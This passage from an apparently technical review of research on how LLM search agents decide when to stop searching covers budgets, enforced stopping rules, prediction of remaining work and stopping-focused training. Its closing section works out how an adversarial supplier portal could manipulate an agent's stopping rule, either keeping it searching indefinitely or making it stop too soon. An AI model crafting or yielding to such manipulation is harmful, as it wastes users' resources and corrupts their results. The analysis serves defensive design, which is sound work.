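where $m_t$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of histories in each group. An agent that always answers at its sixth action has $a_t = b_t$ at every step, so its $\Delta$ is zero. Evidence-driven stopping makes $\Delta$ positive, because the agent is more likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results.

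For the four open models in the table, $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and −0.02. A slightly negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that has already found something useful may have enough to answer. But even in a second analysis that allowed for this, further useless results did not make the smaller models more likely to stop.

The next experiments tested whether telling the agents more would correct the behaviour. In one, the prompt told the agent to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule at all, with a $\Delta$ of +0.09 and +0.08, compared with +0.37 and +0.33 when the harness enforced it. Showing the three smallest models a running count of their useless judgments left $\Delta$ between −0.24 and −0.14, so losing count was not the problem. Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, even when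 more searching would have returned genuine results. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing a single genuine result on 55% of questions.

### A stated budget becomes a deadline

The basic prompt did not mention that actions were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. In another condition, the researchers told the agents both facts and showed them a countdown. The three smallest models then answered far more often, but mostly with their last permitted action. To confirm that these models were reacting to the deadline, the researchers doubled the budget. The table shows what happened when the tool failed throughout.

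| Agent, told its budget | Searches with 8 actions | Searches with 16 actions | Correct with 8 actions | Correct with 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 13.4 | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 6.7 | 33.0% | 34.7% |

The smaller models doubled their searches with no benefit. Qwen3-32B usually answered well before the deadline, but it also searched longer when it had more actions, and its $\Delta$ was zero.

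An earlier study, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), found more benefit in telling agents their budget. Agents that could see their remaining budget changed strategy and got better results with fewer resources. In one of the paper's examples, an agent without that information used up its budget on brute-force searches. The two findings are compatible, because seeing the budget can help an agent ration searches that might work without helping it notice that the tool has failed.

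### Letting the harness stop the agent

In the enforced version of the rule, the harness removes the search actions after five useless results in a row, so the agent can only answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six schedules.

| Agent | Unaided | Told its budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
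| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | | 59.8% | |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | | 42.7% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | | 65.3% | |

The rule raised success for every agent, though Claude Sonnet 5's gain could be due to chance. The agents that answered at the sixth action under the rule still did so when the budget doubled. The four open models also kept their gains on 300 new questions.

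Only part of the gain came from reading the evidence. A control test replaced the agent's judgments with random ones that were "useless" just as often, but at arbitrary steps. The real judgments did better by only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random version achieved about three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit came from forcing an answer at all.

How much an agent gains by stopping also depends on what it can do next. These agents could answer trivia questions from memory. On a second task, they had to judge whether a claim was true, so a guess was right half the time, and the rule raised success by 13 to 20 points. The purchasing agent can't remember a lead time it has never seen, so unless it could escalate or switch, stopping would save it only the remaining searches.

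The study also tested whether agents would switch tools. The researchers added a slower backup tool that always worked and told the agents to use it when the first tool was not helpful. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Disabling the failed tool after five useless results raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on those questions from 5% to 22%.

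### Where the budget did as well or better

On success rate alone, the stated budget did as well as the enforced rule. It beat the rule by nine points for Qwen2.5-7B, and the differences for the other three open models were small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-7B's main fault was answering too early, which the countdown discouraged. The rule had no effect until five results had failed. In all 14 planned tests of the combination, using both was no more than five points worse than using either one alone.

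Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when the prompt stated both its budget and a penalty of 0.05 points per search. On 200 questions, it got 66.3% right, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule. It answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Part of the lead may come from fewer formatting errors in the newer runs.

The rule did worst when the tool recovered just after the rule fired. In an extra test, the first five results failed and the rest were genuine. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 41.0% unaided, 39.7% with the stated budget and 19.7% under the rule. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 42.7%, 40.3% and 29.0%. The researchers had chosen the threshold of five using practice questions where the tool recovered after at most three failures.

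The rule also adds overhead that the success figures don't include, because the harness prompts the agent for a judgment after every result. If each judgment used as many resources as a search, the rule would be less efficient than the stated budget. The harness can avoid most of this overhead by checking the reasoning the agent already writes for key phrases. That worked about as well for three of the four open models, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely assesses results in writing.

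The researchers also calculated which simple stopping rule would have worked best on the three smallest models' runs. When each search carried a penalty, the best rule always included a fixed limit on the number of results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best rule was to stop after three results. For the other two models, it was to stop after three useless results in a row or after a fixed limit of four to seven results, whichever came first.

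### Claude Sonnet 5 as a partial exception

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence. It answered on 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout. At the same step, it was 12 points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if the tool had failed from the third result. (The researchers had not saved most of its judgments, so they compared the failure schedules instead.)

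The agent still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. With the rule enforced, its success rate on the failing tool rose from 40% to 51%.

More reasoning did not have the same effect as a better model. When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before each action, it answered on 97% of questions with a failing tool, up from 11%. But it also answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to use a search tool, did not base its stopping decisions on the evidence either. The study did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may do better than Claude Sonnet 5.

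### Predicting how much work remains

Recognising a useless result is easier than predicting whether the whole task will fail. Lin and colleagues tested five models on that prediction: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering multi-step research questions, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse over 24 weeks.

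The researchers first recorded complete runs, then replayed each one turn by turn to the same model. At each turn, they asked it to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need to succeed, or to say that success had become impossible. Because they asked after the runs had finished, the estimates did not add to the resources the runs used.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining work more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that did better at the task were not much better at predicting. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 76%, but its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 23% of the time.

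Although these warnings came late, a harness that stopped each run the first time the model called success impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 points, because some of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and almost zero on the research questions, where runs were too short for a warning to come in time.

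Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of the task. Suppose 40% of runs fail, all runs cost the same, and the harness saves half the cost of each failed run but loses 3 successes in every 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, it saves the cost of 20 runs, or a little under 7 runs per lost success. Stopping early is then worthwhile only if finishing the task is worth less than about 7 times the cost of a run.

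Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether the box puzzle was still solvable from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the remaining work contained the true amount only 47% of the time. Little of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

### Spending a small budget well

Agents can also use a fixed budget more or less wisely. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, tested a controller that decides at each step whether the agent should search, split the question into parts or answer. Its score for each action is roughly

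$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{progress}+\text{structure}-\text{penalty})}{\text{cost}}.$$

The first term estimates how much the action would advance the task. The second adjusts for features of the search so far, such as signs that the agent is repeating earlier steps. The penalty makes further searching less attractive when the budget is tight. Like Ross's ranking of boxes by chance of success per unit of cost, the score divides a benefit by a penalty, but its weights are set by hand and are not guaranteed to be optimal.

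The budgets were very small, from one search and 100 tokens of output to three searches and 500 tokens, and any run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. The researchers compared the controller with four other methods on four sets of questions. With Qwen3-32B, the controller had the best score in 7 of the 16 combinations of question set and budget and tied for best in 2 more. It did best when budgets were tight. With the largest of the three models, the results were mixed, and other methods often scored higher at larger budgets.

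Removing the budget penalty hurt performance the most overall. On one question set, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.43, where 1 means every answer matched the correct one word for word. A larger budget did not always help. On another set, the controller scored 0.60 with two searches and 300 tokens but 0.56 with three searches and 500 tokens. The researchers suggest that additional searches can be redundant or make the final answer less reliable.

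All the methods had the same hard limits, so the experiment shows that an agent can benefit from taking its remaining budget into account. It doesn't compare a budget with stopping on evidence alone.

### Teaching a model when it knows enough

Training might produce evidence-driven stopping where prompting rarely does. But good stops tend to come late in a conversation, so a model trained on examples of them can learn to rely on the length of the conversation instead of the evidence. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide, after each patient answer in a simulated medical interview, whether there was enough information for a diagnosis. After ordinary training, the model became more likely to stop as the interview went on, whatever the patient had said.

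To solve this, they trained the model on pairs of nearly identical interviews. They looked for a question whose answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled the interview up to that point "stop". They then replaced the last question and answer so that the chance fell below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Both interviews are the same length, so the model can't tell them apart by counting questions. They also added a written explanation of each decision.

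The baseline for each model was a plain step budget that always stopped after that model's average number of questions. On new cases similar to the training data, the untrained model and the one with ordinary training did about as well as their budgets, while the model trained on pairs did better than its budget. On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, the first two did worse than their budgets, and the model trained on pairs still did better, but by a smaller margin. Training on pairs also helped a model decide when to stop working on mathematics problems, and it answered more of them correctly with fewer tokens.

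These models were small, and they had to decide whether they had learned enough to answer, not whether a source had failed. The result still suggests that training can produce evidence-driven stopping if the evidence in the examples varies independently of the step count.

Tests of whether an agent knows when not to act need the same care. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an agent as abstaining when it refuses, asks for clarification or withholds an important action because the result would be wrong, harmful or unjustified. The agent may discover a reason to abstain only after using its tools, and by then it may have done something it can't undo. The benchmark covers eight kinds of situation and pairs tasks where the agent should act with tasks where it should abstain. It scores both together, which penalises an agent that refuses everything.

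Another benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), gives agents a fixed search budget. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* points out that this budget acts as a deadline. An agent could therefore appear to know when to stop while reacting only to the budget.

### Reservation values in place of a budget

Language models have no reliable estimate of what another step will bring. Where software can calculate such an estimate, a rule based on reservation values can replace a step budget. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied searches for the best settings of a machine-learning system. Each test of a setting takes computing time, and a statistical model uses the results so far to predict how untested settings would perform.

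One test is informative about similar settings, so the options are not independent and Weitzman's rule is no longer optimal. Xie and colleagues adapt it by recalculating every reservation value after each test. If $y$ is the best value found so far, the search stops when

$$E\left[\max(f(x)-y,\,0)\right]\le c(x)$$

for every untested setting $x$, where $f(x)$ is its unknown value and $c(x)$ the cost of testing it. In other words, no single test is worth its price.

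They prove that if the statistical model is right and the searcher uses reservation values or improvement per unit of cost to choose what to test, following this rule is, on average, never worse than stopping after the first test. Until the search stops, each test improves the best value by at least its cost on average. The total improvement averages at most $U$, the expected gap between the first setting and the best one. If the first test costs $C$, the whole search therefore costs at most $U + C$ on average.

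The same result lets a searcher with an average budget of $B$ apply the rule after multiplying the amount of budget each test uses by $U/(B-C)$. For example, if 50 points of accuracy are at stake and 10,000 seconds remain after the first test, each second should count as 0.005 points. Searches then stay within the budget on average, but a single search may exceed it.

Xie and colleagues compared the rule with several alternatives on 35 data sets from one benchmark and three from another. It was competitive on about three quarters of the 35. Over 50 runs on each of six data sets, the rule failed to stop within 200 tests only 8 times out of 300. A rule based on confidence bounds, which ignores the cost of testing, failed to stop 288 times.

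The reservation-value rule usually came close to the best fixed number of tests, which is a demanding comparison because nobody knows that number until the runs are over. On two of the three image data sets, the rule stopped noticeably late at one of the three cost levels, probably because the statistical model fitted the data badly. The researchers also set a fixed minimum number of tests before any rule could stop the search, because early estimates were too unstable.

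### One useful-looking result in every five

None of these experiments included an attacker or tested a rule designed for the worst case, such as minmax regret. The tools in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* failed on fixed schedules. The discussion below of how an opponent could exploit the five-in-a-row rule is therefore an argument, supported by those results where they apply.

The harness stops the search after five consecutive "useless" judgments from the agent, and any other judgment resets the count to zero. A supplier that runs a records portal can therefore keep this rule from ever stopping the search by repeatedly showing four irrelevant orders followed by one that looks promising, such as an order for the right part with the lead time missing. The supplier can arrange these results in advance, without watching the agent. Lowering the limit to three would force it to supply a promising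 order every third time instead of every fifth.

The supplier may not even need a pattern. In one version of the experiment, the tool returned pages on the right subject with the key facts removed. Qwen3-32B called these pages useless only 76% of the time, so its own mistakes kept resetting the count. If each result has an independent chance $s$ of being judged useless, the average number of results before five useless ones in a row is

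$$\frac{1-s^5}{(1-s)\,s^5}.$$

That is 5.5 results for $s = 0.97$ but 12.3 for $s = 0.76$, which is more than the eight-action budget allows. In the experiment, Qwen3-32B reached five in a row on 122 of the 300 questions with these pages and on 284 with unrelated paragraphs. It got 25.3% right under the enforced rule and 35.3% when it knew its budget.

The harness could count all useless results instead of only consecutive ones. This would stop the supplier from resetting the count, but it would also cut honest searches short. The open models labeled between 35% and 73% of genuine results useless, often with good reason, since most paragraphs in a working library don't contain the answer. If half of genuine results are labeled useless, this rule would end an honest search after ten results on average, much like a step budget of ten.

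Wald's test is harder to manipulate because a promising result offsets earlier failures without erasing them. In the earlier example of a search tool that may be broken, one relevant result followed by four irrelevant ones multiplies the odds that the tool works by 0.23. If the odds start at 1 and the supplier repeats this pattern, the agent concludes after 14 results that the tool is broken. The supplier could still keep the search going indefinitely, but would have to make about one result in three look relevant.

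If the harness also ends the search after 20 results in total, resetting the five-in-a-row count can add at most 15 searches. As with the LoopTrap attacks, the harness has to enforce this limit whatever the agent believes.

A total limit doesn't help against a supplier that wants the agent to stop too soon. Such a supplier can show five irrelevant orders and put the genuine one sixth, as in the test that halved Qwen3-8B's success. In terms of the ski-rental problem, suppose escalating is equivalent to 20 steps. An agent that escalates after five failures can then use the equivalent of 25 steps to find an order that one more search would have found in six.
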